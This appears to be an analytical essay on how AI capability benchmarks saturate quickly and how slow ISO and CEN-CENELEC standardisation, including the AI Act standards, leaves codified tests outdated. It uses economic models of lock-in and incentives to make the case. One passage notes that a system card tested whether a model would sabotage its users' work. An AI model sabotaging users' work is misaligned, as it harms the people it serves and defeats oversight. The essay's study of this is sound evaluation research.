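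The tasks also differ from most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear success criteria. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's internal data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Because METR did not measure these horizons itself, the ratios don't show how far off its own measurements were. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. The six included the two top models on Epoch's general capability index.

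### How quickly benchmarks run out

The history of the ARC-AGI benchmarks is unusually easy to date because ARC Prize, the foundation behind them, announces each new version and verifies scores. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, tests whether a model can infer the rule behind a few coloured-grid puzzles and apply it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places the model in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore and work out the goal.

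| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

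The May 2025 figure comes from Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2, and the December one from ARC Prize (2025). *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives the launch score for ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month's results from ARC Prize in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb".

How much room for improvement ARC-AGI-3 still has depends on the set-up. The 70.3% score comes from the standard one, which treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% in September with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November, also with an adapted set-up. The test was therefore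 saturated within six months of its launch when models used an adapted set-up, but could still separate models under the standard one.

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about which set-up was fair. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official set-up, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that this set-up handicapped the model by discarding its reasoning after each move. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings allows fair comparison, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both arguments have merit: the official set-up helps people compare models, and the adapter better shows what customers can get from one. ARC Prize now labels and reports the two separately. A safety standard that allowed only the official set-up would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra's score by 37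 percentage points.

ARC Prize's expectations went out of date just as quickly. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its team thought models might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting with the adapter, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Benchmark designers can't reliably predict which metric will still separate people from models half a year later, so a standards committee probably can't either.

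Other test sets are also becoming saturated. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers 37 benchmarks of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-5.5 had saturated four of them, and GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten.

These are individual cases, and evaluators tend to write about the benchmarks that saturate fastest. Akhtar and colleagues studied a broader sample of 60 text-based benchmarks. They began with 190 that had appeared in major developers' reports between 2022 and 2025, kept those in regular use, and added others that were widely cited or filled gaps. For each benchmark, they compared the scores of the best and fifth-best models. If *R* is the gap between the two scores divided by its standard error (how much the gap might vary by chance), their saturation index is exp(−R²). The index approaches 1 as the top models become impossible to tell apart.

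By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The share was 42.9% among those released within the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this rise with age wasn't statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Hiding the test questions made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks in the sample did this, so the evidence that secrecy doesn't help is weak.

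The count of 29 is sensitive to how Akhtar and colleagues treated benchmark size. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had the square root of its number of questions. For a 400-question benchmark on which the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.84 (high saturation) with 20 effective questions, but about 0.03 (low) with all 400. When they switched to the full number, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% remained in the same saturation category. Their ranking is therefore more dependable than their headline finding that nearly half had saturated.

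The index also can't measure a benchmark's lifespan, because it describes a single point in time. It can be high even when the leading models are all stuck at a mediocre score, and a new kind of model might then make the benchmark useful again. Nobody seems to have established how long a benchmark typically stays informative. The ARC-AGI cases suggest that it can be less than two years, and less than one for a particular set-up.

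### One laboratory's reports, three years apart

Anthropic's safety documents show how these changes affected the evidence behind a release. Its July 2023 model card for Claude 2 consisted mostly of question-and-answer results. The card covered maths, coding, law exams, truthfulness and bias, along with people's preferences between models. To test responses to harmful requests, Anthropic ran 328 prompts from its red teaming, and another model flagged four of the answers as worse than a refusal.

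By February 2026, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 had long chapters on agents, safeguards, biological and cyber risks, and the model's conduct, including whether it would sabotage its users' work. Much of this testing involved multi-step tasks and experts, and Anthropic used the results to help decide which level of protection the model needed.

But some of the newer tests had also become too easy. Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's cyber evaluations and most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so the research tests could no longer help rule out the next danger level. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Such a survey may be the best evidence available at short notice, but it is hard for an outsider to repeat, and the respondents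 worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

### What changed and what lasted

The task sets changed fastest. Evaluators moved from question sets in 2022 to bug fixes, and then to tasks lasting several hours or a week. A rule that named any one of these would soon have needed an amendment.

Elicitation changed nearly as fast, because developers keep adding ways for models to use tools and remember earlier work. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 set-up, raising only the reasoning effort from low to maximum increased GPT-6 Astra's score from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it scored above 96% at every effort level. A standard that fixed the adapter's settings in 2026 might look as outdated in 2028 as the 2023 scaffold does now.

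Fixed thresholds are risky because whether a model crosses them depends on both the tasks and the set-up. For example, a rule might require extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above three hours. GPT-5 would have fallen below that threshold on METR's original task set, which put it at 138 minutes, but above it on the January 2026 set, which put it at 214 minutes. The model hadn't changed, and the new estimate was within the old confidence interval. A rule that compared a new model with an older one on the same tasks would avoid some of this problem, as long as neither model had saturated the tasks.

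Contamination checks have remained necessary throughout, but the methods differ. BIG-bench used canary strings in 2022. METR now keeps some tasks private and, when another company hosts an open model, looks for a host that will not retain the data. A standard could require testers to check whether a model might have seen the answers and report what they found. It shouldn't prescribe canary strings, which only work if developers look for them.

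Reported uncertainty has become more useful as tests near their limits. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 showed that the 12-hour estimate was rough. But METR's intervals reflect variation between tasks and runs, and as ErnestScribbler's analysis shows, they leave out possible error in the human times, which could be larger. A rule that required only "a 95% confidence interval" would let testers omit such errors, so it should also require them to list the sources of error that the interval doesn't cover.

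Reproducibility was central to HELM in 2022 and is still useful. When METR moved from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran the same five models on the same tasks in both and found that two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria. It could measure that difference because it had kept its tasks, code and results. But keeping records doesn't guarantee that others can repeat a test. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original data, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It would still make sense to require evaluators to preserve transcripts, settings and scoring code for withdrawn models, since outsiders could check the old results even if they couldn't rerun the test.

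## How long it takes to write and revise a standard

An international standard can take three years to write, and its committee may then leave it unchanged for five years or more. METR, by comparison, had to overhaul its time-horizon tasks twice in 20 months. How outdated a test in a standard becomes depends on the delay between settling the text and applying it, and on the wait for the next edition.

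### From proposal to publication

Suppose someone proposes the invented test with forty practice networks to ISO and IEC in January 2027. National standards bodies first vote on whether to start the project, which normally takes 12 weeks. A working group then writes a draft and may put it to the full committee for an eight-week ballot. The project has up to 24 months to reach the enquiry, the stage at which all national bodies can comment and vote, according to training slides from Standard Norge, Norway's standards body. Translation takes eight weeks and the vote another 12. According to ISO, the draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

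By default there is no further vote, though a committee can add one. The whole process takes up to 36 months, so the one-hour limit might not appear in print until January 2030. The quickest route goes straight to the enquiry and can take as little as nine months, but the text must be nearly finished when the project starts.

An older ISO planning guide also had a default track of three years, with an accelerated track of two. Some projects evidently took much longer, because ISO at one point lowered the limit after which it would cancel an unpublished project from seven years to five.

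European standards go through similar stages, plus a legal one at the end. The table uses dates from the AI Act standards where they exist.

| Stage | ISO and IEC | CEN-CENELEC, for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week vote | Request from the Commission, which CEN and CENELEC accept |
| Drafting | Up to 24 months | 25 months for the risk management draft |
| Enquiry | 8 weeks for translation, then a 12-week vote | 2 months for the risk management draft |
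| Final vote | Optional, 8 weeks | Usual, but CEN-CENELEC can now skip it |
| Publication | Up to 36 months after the start | July 2026 for EN 18286 |
| Legal citation | None | About 3 months after publication for EN 18286 |
| First periodic review | After 5 years | After 5 years |

Even before publication, a major change after the enquiry is awkward because the national bodies voted on a different draft. The best time to propose eight-hour runs is therefore during drafting, which may be two or three years before any firm uses the standard.

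DIN's project page *Artificial intelligence* gives 15 April 2025 as the start date for the ISO/IEC specification on AI red teaming and still lists it as an approved work item, an early stage. If the specification took the full 36 months, it would come out in April 2028. It may come out sooner, since a technical specification doesn't need the full enquiry.

### The AI Act standards

The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC had just under two years to cover ten subjects, less time than ISO allows by default for a single standard. They also had to start from the proposed AI Act, which the EU was still negotiating. The EU published the final text in July 2024, almost 14 months into the work.

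That September, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission about "significant delays". In April 2025, Euronews (2025) quoted them as expecting the work to extend into 2026. Two months later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the original request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. According to the European Parliament's researchers, CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines.

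EN 18286, the quality management standard, was the first to be cited in the Official Journal. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025. The enquiry closed on 22 January 2026, and the standard was published that summer. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, the Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026. This was about three years and five months after the request, and 18 months after the original deadline.

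Citation itself was fairly quick, perhaps because the European Commission had been checking drafts. In its reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry, the Commission says that a dozen of its officials reviewed and commented on all the drafts in February 2025. It also sends observers to the committee's meetings, who can spot problems before publication, when they are easier to fix.

The other standards have taken longer. DIN's page for its version of the risk management standard gives April 2024 as the start of the project. In late 2025, ETUC reported that the drafters were working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the text and hoped to finish by mid-December. The enquiry on CEN-CENELEC's draft didn't open until 7 May 2026, and a separate comment period for German readers didn't end until 11 November.

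Work on accuracy has fallen further behind schedule. In December 2025, the committee planned to send a joint draft on accuracy and robustness to enquiry on 11 February 2026. It has since separated the two subjects, and the accuracy project began only in August. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it again.

The Commission blamed the delay largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. A presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) adds that the standards are the first of their kind and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. Reaching consensus among participants from more than 20 countries also took time. The Commission reviewed a working draft on cybersecurity and found enough problems that the drafters had to rewrite it comprehensively.

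These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that adding people doesn't quickly solve the problem. The committee was short of the right expertise and also had to train many newcomers. But the AI Act standards look very late mainly because the Commission planned for a pace that standards bodies rarely achieve. EN 18286 took 41 months, only five months longer than ISO's default maximum, even though that figure doesn't include legal citation.

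### The decision to shorten the procedure

In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional and temporary measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then give them to the working groups for final comments. If a draft passed its enquiry, CEN-CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote that normally follows. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

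The decision quickly drew objections. Bertuzzi's *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (2025) called it "unprecedented" and reported strong opposition from specialists who were writing the standards. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), leaders of several of the projects then sent a letter asking for the usual process back, arguing that handpicked drafting groups broke the organisations' own rules and the core principles of standardisation. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

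CEN-CENELEC replied that the enquiry would stay open to all national members and stakeholders. The committee's chair also prepared an implementation plan to address the experts' concerns. But comments from the enquiry might no longer change the current edition, because where CEN-CENELEC skips the formal vote, the committee will deal with them in the next version. It will start preparing that version immediately after publication.

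For a test method, this second change is probably riskier than the first. A small group may write a good test, and if it makes a mistake, the enquiry gives others a chance to find it. But suppose a national body points out during the enquiry that the one-hour limit hides what models can do. Under the shortened procedure, CEN-CENELEC could publish the limit anyway. If the Commission then cited the standard, firms would get a presumption of conformity from a test the committee already knew was flawed. CEN-CENELEC has promised to start on the next version, but hasn't set a date for finishing it.

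Accepting that risk is defensible. Without a standard, each firm has to work out for itself how to comply, and a flawed first edition may be more useful than a better one two years later. This argument is weaker now that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, because the committee has more time to handle comments before firms have to comply.

It isn't clear how much time the measures have saved. The working group agreed on EN 18286 on the day the boards' meeting began, so the small drafting group did not help write it. At least two of the requested standards, those on cybersecurity and accuracy, will miss the target of late 2026. CEN-CENELEC plans to publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027.

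The rush has also delayed other work. Two weeks before adopting these measures, the technical board stopped registering new AI projects that weren't directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause was to last until the requested standards had been through their enquiries. The committee writing the risk management standard had already set aside a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the standard sooner. If someone had proposed a better test method in late 2025, the committee might have had to wait before starting work on it.

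### Review intervals and actual ages

Both ISO and CEN review their standards every five years, but a review only determines whether to write a new edition. CEN's *Review of European Standards* gives members 20 weeks, starting five years after publication, to recommend what to do with a standard. The technical committee then votes by simple majority to confirm, revise or withdraw it. Confirmation leaves the text unchanged. During a revision, the old edition remains valid until the new one replaces it.

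A committee, a national member or the Commission can ask for an earlier review. Withdrawal is harder, because CEN's policy is to withdraw a standard without a replacement only if the technology is obsolete. A bad test for a current technology would therefore normally stay in place while the committee wrote a better one. If the EU has cited the standard, a member state or the European Parliament can also object that it doesn't fully meet the legal requirements, and the Commission can then restrict or remove the citation.

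A standard can be reviewed without being revised. SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check* reports that the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, passed its five-year review unchanged. BSI, the British standards body, later gave September 2026 as the target for a new edition, 11 years after the previous one.

Other organisations use different rules. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards for computing and electronics, keeps a standard active for ten years and makes it inactive if nobody has revised it by then. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no periodic review. It used to require annual reviews of protocols that had not yet become full standards, but dropped the rule in 2011 because nobody had been doing the reviews and this had caused no apparent harm. Volunteers write a new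 version when enough of them think one is needed.

The International Code Council, which publishes model building codes in the United States, issues a new edition on a fixed three-year schedule, with whatever changes its members have approved.

| Organisation | Official rule | Actual gaps between editions |
|---|---|---|
| ISO | Review after 5 years | ISO 9001: 6 to 8 years for the first five editions |
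| CEN | Review after 5 years | Same as ISO where CEN adopts an ISO standard |
| IEEE | Revise within 10 years or become inactive | Floating-point arithmetic: 23 years, then 11 |
| IETF | No periodic review | Web encryption protocol TLS, 1.2 to 1.3: 10 years |
| International Code Council | New edition every 3 years | International Building Code: 3 years |

These standards show that the official interval can be a poor guide to when the text will change. They are well known rather than randomly sampled, so they don't show how old a typical standard is. Long gaps are often harmless. The rules of computer arithmetic didn't need rewriting every few years, and a stable text let manufacturers build compatible chips.

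Even the building codes, which are revised on schedule, can be old by the time they apply. A model code has no legal force until a state or city adopts it, and many states and cities take years. A new edition of an AI standard in Europe faces a similar delay if the European Commission is slow to cite it.

### How much usefulness a slow cycle costs

A simple calculation shows how the two intervals combine. Assume that a test is fully useful on the day the committee settles its text, and that its usefulness then halves every *h* years. After *a* years, the share left is 2^(−a/h). If the test takes effect *L* years after the committee settles it, and a new edition replaces it *R* years after that, then it is in force from age *L* to age *L* + *R*. Its average usefulness over that period is

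h × (2^(−L/h) − 2^(−(L+R)/h)) / (R × ln 2),

where ln 2 is about 0.693 and comes from averaging a quantity that halves at regular intervals.

Take *L* = 1.5 and *R* = 5. The first figure is close to the 17 months between the publication of EN 18286 and the start of the first high-risk obligations, and the second is CEN's review interval. If usefulness halves every year, the test has 35% of its original usefulness left when it takes effect and 1% when the new edition replaces it. The average is

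(0.354 − 0.011) / (5 × 0.693) ≈ 0.10, or 10%.

A faster process with *L* = 0.5 and *R* = 2 would start at 71%, end at 18% and average 38%. The table shows how much the result depends on the half-life.

| Half-life of the test | Slow cycle (*L* = 1.5, *R* = 5) | Fast cycle (*L* = 0.5, *R* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 38% |
| 2 years | 28% | 61% |
| 5 years | 59% | 81% |

The half-life is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured one for AI evaluations. One year is plausible for a fixed set of difficult tasks, given how quickly models caught up with ARC-AGI-3 and METR's tasks. A requirement to keep transcripts would last much longer. With a half-life of five years, slow revision does much less harm, and a committee might reasonably prefer it for stability.

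With a one-year half-life, the initial delay matters about as much as the length of the revision cycle. Cutting *L* from 1.5 years to 0.5 while keeping *R* at five years doubles the test's average usefulness to 20%. Cutting *R* from five years to two while keeping *L* at 1.5 years raises it to 19%. Even if a committee revised the test continuously, a 1.5-year delay would limit its usefulness to 35%.

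The slow cycle in the table may also be too optimistic. If a committee waited for its five-year review and then took three years to write the new edition, *R* would be eight, and the average would fall to 6%.

Real tests decay less smoothly than this. A benchmark may work well until models saturate it and then be almost useless. If a test were fully useful for exactly one year and worthless afterwards, the slow cycle would bring it into force after it had become worthless. The fast cycle would get six months of use from it in two years, an average usefulness of 25%. The calculation also ignores the benefits of keeping a test unchanged, such as comparable results from year to year and time for firms to prepare.

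## Why an outdated test stays in force

The people involved are often better off keeping an old test, even when they all know it is out of date. Slow procedures explain why a better edition of a standard comes late, but not why firms keep using the old test while they wait, since European law usually lets them choose another method. They also don't explain why a committee might vote to confirm the old test at its five-year review.

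Suppose a cited standard now names the invented test, with its forty practice networks and one-hour runs, and researchers agree that eight-hour runs would show much more of what a model can do.

### Who gains from keeping the test

The one-hour runs give the developer legal certainty, because an authority that doubts its compliance has to prove that it hasn't complied. Eight-hour runs cost more and might reveal an ability that the developer has to guard against before release. Large developers may also want to defend an elaborate test because it raises barriers for potential competitors. Abdu and Jacobs note that powerful companies sometimes advocate complex standards for this reason.

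A testing laboratory that runs the test for developers has trained its staff and set up its equipment for one-hour runs. It can't recover what it spent on this, so in principle the expense shouldn't affect its view of the new test. But if the test changed, the laboratory would have to spend again and would lose its lead over laboratories that never learned the old method. Its clients also don't pay it to criticise the standard. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conformity assessments, which aim at compliance, from audits by researchers and civil society, which aim to prevent or uncover harm. It also warns that auditors under contract to a developer may cater to the developer's interests.

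Regulators get more blame for approving a new test that fails than for keeping an old one that fails. If a model causes harm after passing a new test, critics can point to the official's approval of that test, whereas an official who kept the old test was following the standard. Suppose the old test misses ten of every 100 dangerous models and the new one misses six. If the official is blamed for all six failures under the new test but only a quarter of the ten under the old one, the better test brings 6 units of blame and the worse one 2.5. Economists have long made this argument about drug regulators. Keeping the old test can bring more blame, though, if reporters learn that the authority ignored researchers' warnings about it. AI regulators have too short a record to show whether they tend to keep old tests or replace them.

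Trading partners may accept each other's test results only if everyone uses the same method. Governments accept each other's animal toxicity data on this basis, and security certificates in a similar way. If ten countries accept the same test, a developer can run it once instead of ten times. If one of them switches to eight-hour runs on its own, developers must run the new test for that country and the old one for the other nine, and they will probably complain to the country that switched.

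Some indirect evidence suggests that common methods are worth having. Blind and Münch (2024), in *The interplay between innovation, standards and regulation in a globalising economy*, studied 26 high-income countries from 1998 to 2018. They found that international standards were associated with more research spending and more patents, while national standards were associated with fewer patents. These are correlations across all kinds of standards, so they are weak evidence about test methods in particular. But if common methods do bring such benefits, partners have a legitimate reason to resist a change that only some of them want.

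### Excess inertia

In 1985, the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled whether an industry could get stuck with an old standard when a better one was available, an outcome they called excess inertia. In their model, each firm decides whether to switch, and a standard is worth more to a firm when other firms use it too.

If every firm prefers the new standard and knows that the others do, they all switch. The last firm to decide will switch if all the others have, the firm before it can foresee this, and so on back to the first. But if firms are unsure what the others want, they may stay with the old standard.

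Suppose two developers each get a value of 5 while both use the old test. They would get 7 each if both used the new one, but a developer that switched alone would get only 2, because nobody could compare its results with anything. If *p* is the chance that the other developer follows, switching first is worth

7*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 5*p*.

This exceeds 5 only if *p* is above 60%. If each developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will follow, neither moves, although both would gain if both moved. Waiting is more attractive if the other might go first. With a 25% chance of that, waiting is worth 5.5, and *p* has to exceed 70%.

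If both developers want to switch, they only need to tell each other. But Farrell and Saloner found that talking can make matters worse when preferences differ. A developer that prefers the old test can say so and discourage a rival from switching, even though it might have followed if the rival had switched. In a later paper, they showed that new users can also make the opposite mistake by rushing to a new standard and stranding people who had invested in the old one.

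*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for firms to make their products compatible: adopting a technology separately, negotiating in a standards body, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. A leader in testing might be a government that buys a lot of AI and asks for eight-hour results. A converter would be a study that runs both the one-hour and eight-hour tests on the same models and shows how the scores correspond, much as METR did when it changed its testing software. Conversion only works if the tests measure roughly the same thing. One-hour scores can't be converted reliably if some models improve far more than others with extra time.

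Law adds an obstacle that the 1985 model leaves out. Even if every developer switched to a new test on the same day, only the old test would carry a presumption of conformity, and each developer would have to show that its new test was good enough.

### The cost of proving equivalence

Suppose the listed test, meaning the one the standard names, costs a developer 1 (in units of €100,000, say). A better test costs 3 and has a 70% chance that the authority will accept it as equivalent. If the authority refuses, the developer pays a further 5 for the delay and for running the listed test after all. The expected cost of the better test is therefore

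3 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.5.

That is 3.5 more than the listed test, so the developer will choose the better test only if its other benefits, such as finding faults before customers do, are worth more than 3.5. If they are worth 2.5, the developer will choose the listed test. Any one of the changes in this table would reverse that choice.

| Change | Expected cost, better test | Cost, listed test | Benefits needed | Choice if benefits are 2.5 |
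|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1 | More than 3.5 | Listed test |
| Chance of acceptance rises to 95% | 3.25 | 1 | More than 2.25 | Better test |
| Refusal costs 1 instead of 5 | 3.3 | 1 | More than 2.3 | Better test |
| Better test costs 1.5 instead of 3 | 3 | 1 | More than 2 | Better test |
| Listed test also has a 30% chance of refusal | 4.5 | 2.5 | More than 2 | Better test |

An authority could raise the chance of acceptance by publishing what it counts as equivalent. It could also reduce what a developer loses if refused by giving a preliminary answer before the developer pays for the full test. Neither step would persuade a developer that expects benefits below 2, because the better test costs 2 more to run even when acceptance is certain. That developer would switch only if the better test became cheaper or the listed test became less safe to rely on.

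The developer could also run both tests, which costs 4 and removes the risk of refusal. With the original figures, this is cheaper than relying on the better test alone, and the benefits need only exceed 3. It is also cheaper if the better test costs 1.5. Running both gives the authority and the public better information, but the old test stays in force, and everyone who wants to use the better one pays an extra 1.

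The first developer to apply also takes a risk that could benefit the others. If the authority accepts the better test and treats its decision as a precedent, the expected cost for each later applicant falls from 4.5 to 3. Nine other developers would save 13.5 in total, but the first would receive none of that saving. A trade association could address this by splitting the cost of one application among its members.

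The developer also leaves out benefits to other people. If the better test is worth 1 to the developer and 5 to the public, the total of 6 exceeds the extra 3.5, but the developer will still run the listed test.

### How measured work displaces other work

A listed test can also slow the invention of a better one. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out the reason in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using a model in which an employer wants two kinds of work from an employee but can measure only one. Their example was the controversy over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the exam.

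In the model, the employee divides effort between the two tasks, and the employer chooses how strongly to reward the measured one. Let *b*₁ be the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, *b*₂ the value of a little more unmeasured effort, and *s* the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the employee is indifferent to risk, the best rate of reward for measured effort is

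*b*₁ − *s* × *b*₂.

If *b*₁ = 4 and *b*₂ = 6, the best rate is 4 when the tasks don't compete at all (*s* = 0). It falls to 1 if each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of the other kind. If each unit displaces 0.8, the formula gives −0.8, and an employer who can't charge people for working should offer no reward. Noisy measurements and an employee who dislikes risk bring the best rate closer to zero.

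Sometimes one task makes the other easier, and *s* is negative. For example, building forty practice networks also gives a red team somewhere to work. With *s* at −0.5, the best rate rises to 7. Whether a listed test harms or helps other safety work therefore depends partly on how much equipment and skill the two share.

Holmstrom and Milgrom have a stronger result for cases where the unmeasured work is essential. A homeowner may be able to measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the best contract pays a fixed sum and no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

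In AI testing, the authority is like an employer and the developer is like an employee. Work on the one-hour test is measured, but looking for unexpected dangers and designing the next generation of tests are much harder to measure. A large legal reward for the one-hour test can therefore draw staff away from the work that would eventually replace the test.

The comparison with teachers may overstate the effect. A teacher whose bonus depends on marks gains from every extra one, whereas a developer gets the presumption of conformity once it has followed the standard and gains no further legal benefit from repeating the test. A test that takes two people a fortnight won't displace much other work, but one that occupies most of the safety team before every release would.

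One remedy in the model is to give the two kinds of work to different people, with strong rewards for the measurable kind and weak rewards for the other. For AI, a commercial laboratory could run the listed test for a fee, and a separate institute with a fixed budget could look for new failures and develop new tests.

### How good the evidence for lock-in is

The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example of lock-in, in which people stay with an inferior technology because others use it. Paul David in 1985 and Brian Arthur in 1989 used it to argue that an early accident can commit a market to the wrong design. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the typing experiments, ergonomic studies and early competition between keyboards, and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to its best-known rival, Dvorak. Galbraith and Kay (2025) also call the belief that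 QWERTY is less efficient a misconception. The belief persists, for example in *Standards and innovation*, Blind's 2022 review for ISO, which gives QWERTY as the textbook case of lock-in.

Three ergonomic studies estimated Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY in average typing speed at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. A gain of that size might not justify the effort of retraining, in which case staying with QWERTY was reasonable. Likewise, keeping an old test is excess inertia only if a better one exists and the improvement is large enough to justify the effort of changing.

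The dispute is about markets, however, where the owner of a better product has ways to get people to switch. A keyboard maker, for example, could win typists over with free training. The inventor of a better AI test can offer it for free but can't grant its users a presumption of conformity. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore weaken the most famous example of lock-in, but they don't show that legal lock-in is rare.

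In *The Role of Technology Standards in Product Innovation*, Foucart and Li followed 1,143 British manufacturers from 2006 to 2012. Firms that used technology standards produced more incremental innovation (products new to the firm) but less radical innovation (products new to the market). They explain this as a kind of insurance, since a firm whose risky project fails can still use the standard to catch up with its competitors.

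In their model, insurance makes a breakthrough less valuable to the firm. Suppose a breakthrough earns 1.5, a product built to the standard earns 1, and the firm's existing product earns 0.5. Success is worth an extra 1 to a firm without the standard, but only 0.5 to a firm with it. If research costs would lead the first firm to aim for a 25% chance of success, the second would aim for 12.5%. A listed test might similarly discourage a developer from inventing a better one, because the developer can always comply by using the listed test. But part of the pattern comes from self-selection, as firms with poor prospects of a breakthrough have more reason to use standards. The study also concerns voluntary standards that make products work together, which differ greatly from safety tests.

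Blind, Petersen and Riillo (2017), in *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets*, used the German part of a European innovation survey to study innovation efficiency, roughly what firms get for the resources they put into innovation. They found that the effects of standards and regulation on efficiency reversed with market uncertainty.

| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
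|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam (2025), in *Standards and Innovation*, report the result for standards correctly in the body of their review but misstate it in their summary, where they write that standards may restrict efficiency in more volatile markets.

Frontier AI is among the most uncertain markets, so the German result is some reason to expect voluntary standards to help there. Harmonised standards are harder to classify because they are formally voluntary but carry a legal advantage. The larger that advantage, the more they probably act like regulation, which did worse in uncertain markets. The result also suggests that a standard could help while a market is unsettled and hinder it later, though a study would have to follow the same standards over time to show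 this.

None of these studies measured how long firms keep using an outdated test. Blind says that the effect of reducing variety is hard to determine because nobody has data on what would have happened without the standard. He wants research to identify causes as well as correlations, and suggests randomised trials that compare firms using a standard with a control group. Abdul-Rahman and Ozusaglam add that most research covers mature sectors. The models show that inertia is possible, but the evidence doesn't show how common it is among codified tests.

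### Which conditions already hold for AI

The strongest legal incentive to keep an outdated test does not yet apply to general-purpose models. No test is listed for them, and a developer that follows the Code of Practice can change its tests without proving that the new ones are equivalent. New York City's bias audits are closer to the worked example, because anyone who prefers a better measure must also pay to have the required ratio calculated.

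Coordination is also easier than in Farrell and Saloner's model. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, they can talk to each other, and they can all see from saturated scores when a benchmark has stopped working. At present the field is closer to the opposite of lock-in. Abdu and Jacobs report that new benchmarks constantly appear and that there is little agreement on which suit which purpose, so firms can choose among them strategically. A listed test would limit that choice but add some inertia.

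Measured work competes with unmeasured work even without a standard. Developers already use benchmark scores to sell models, which rewards measured work, and the people who can run a difficult evaluation are often the same people who could design a better one. A legal reward for particular tests would add to this pressure.

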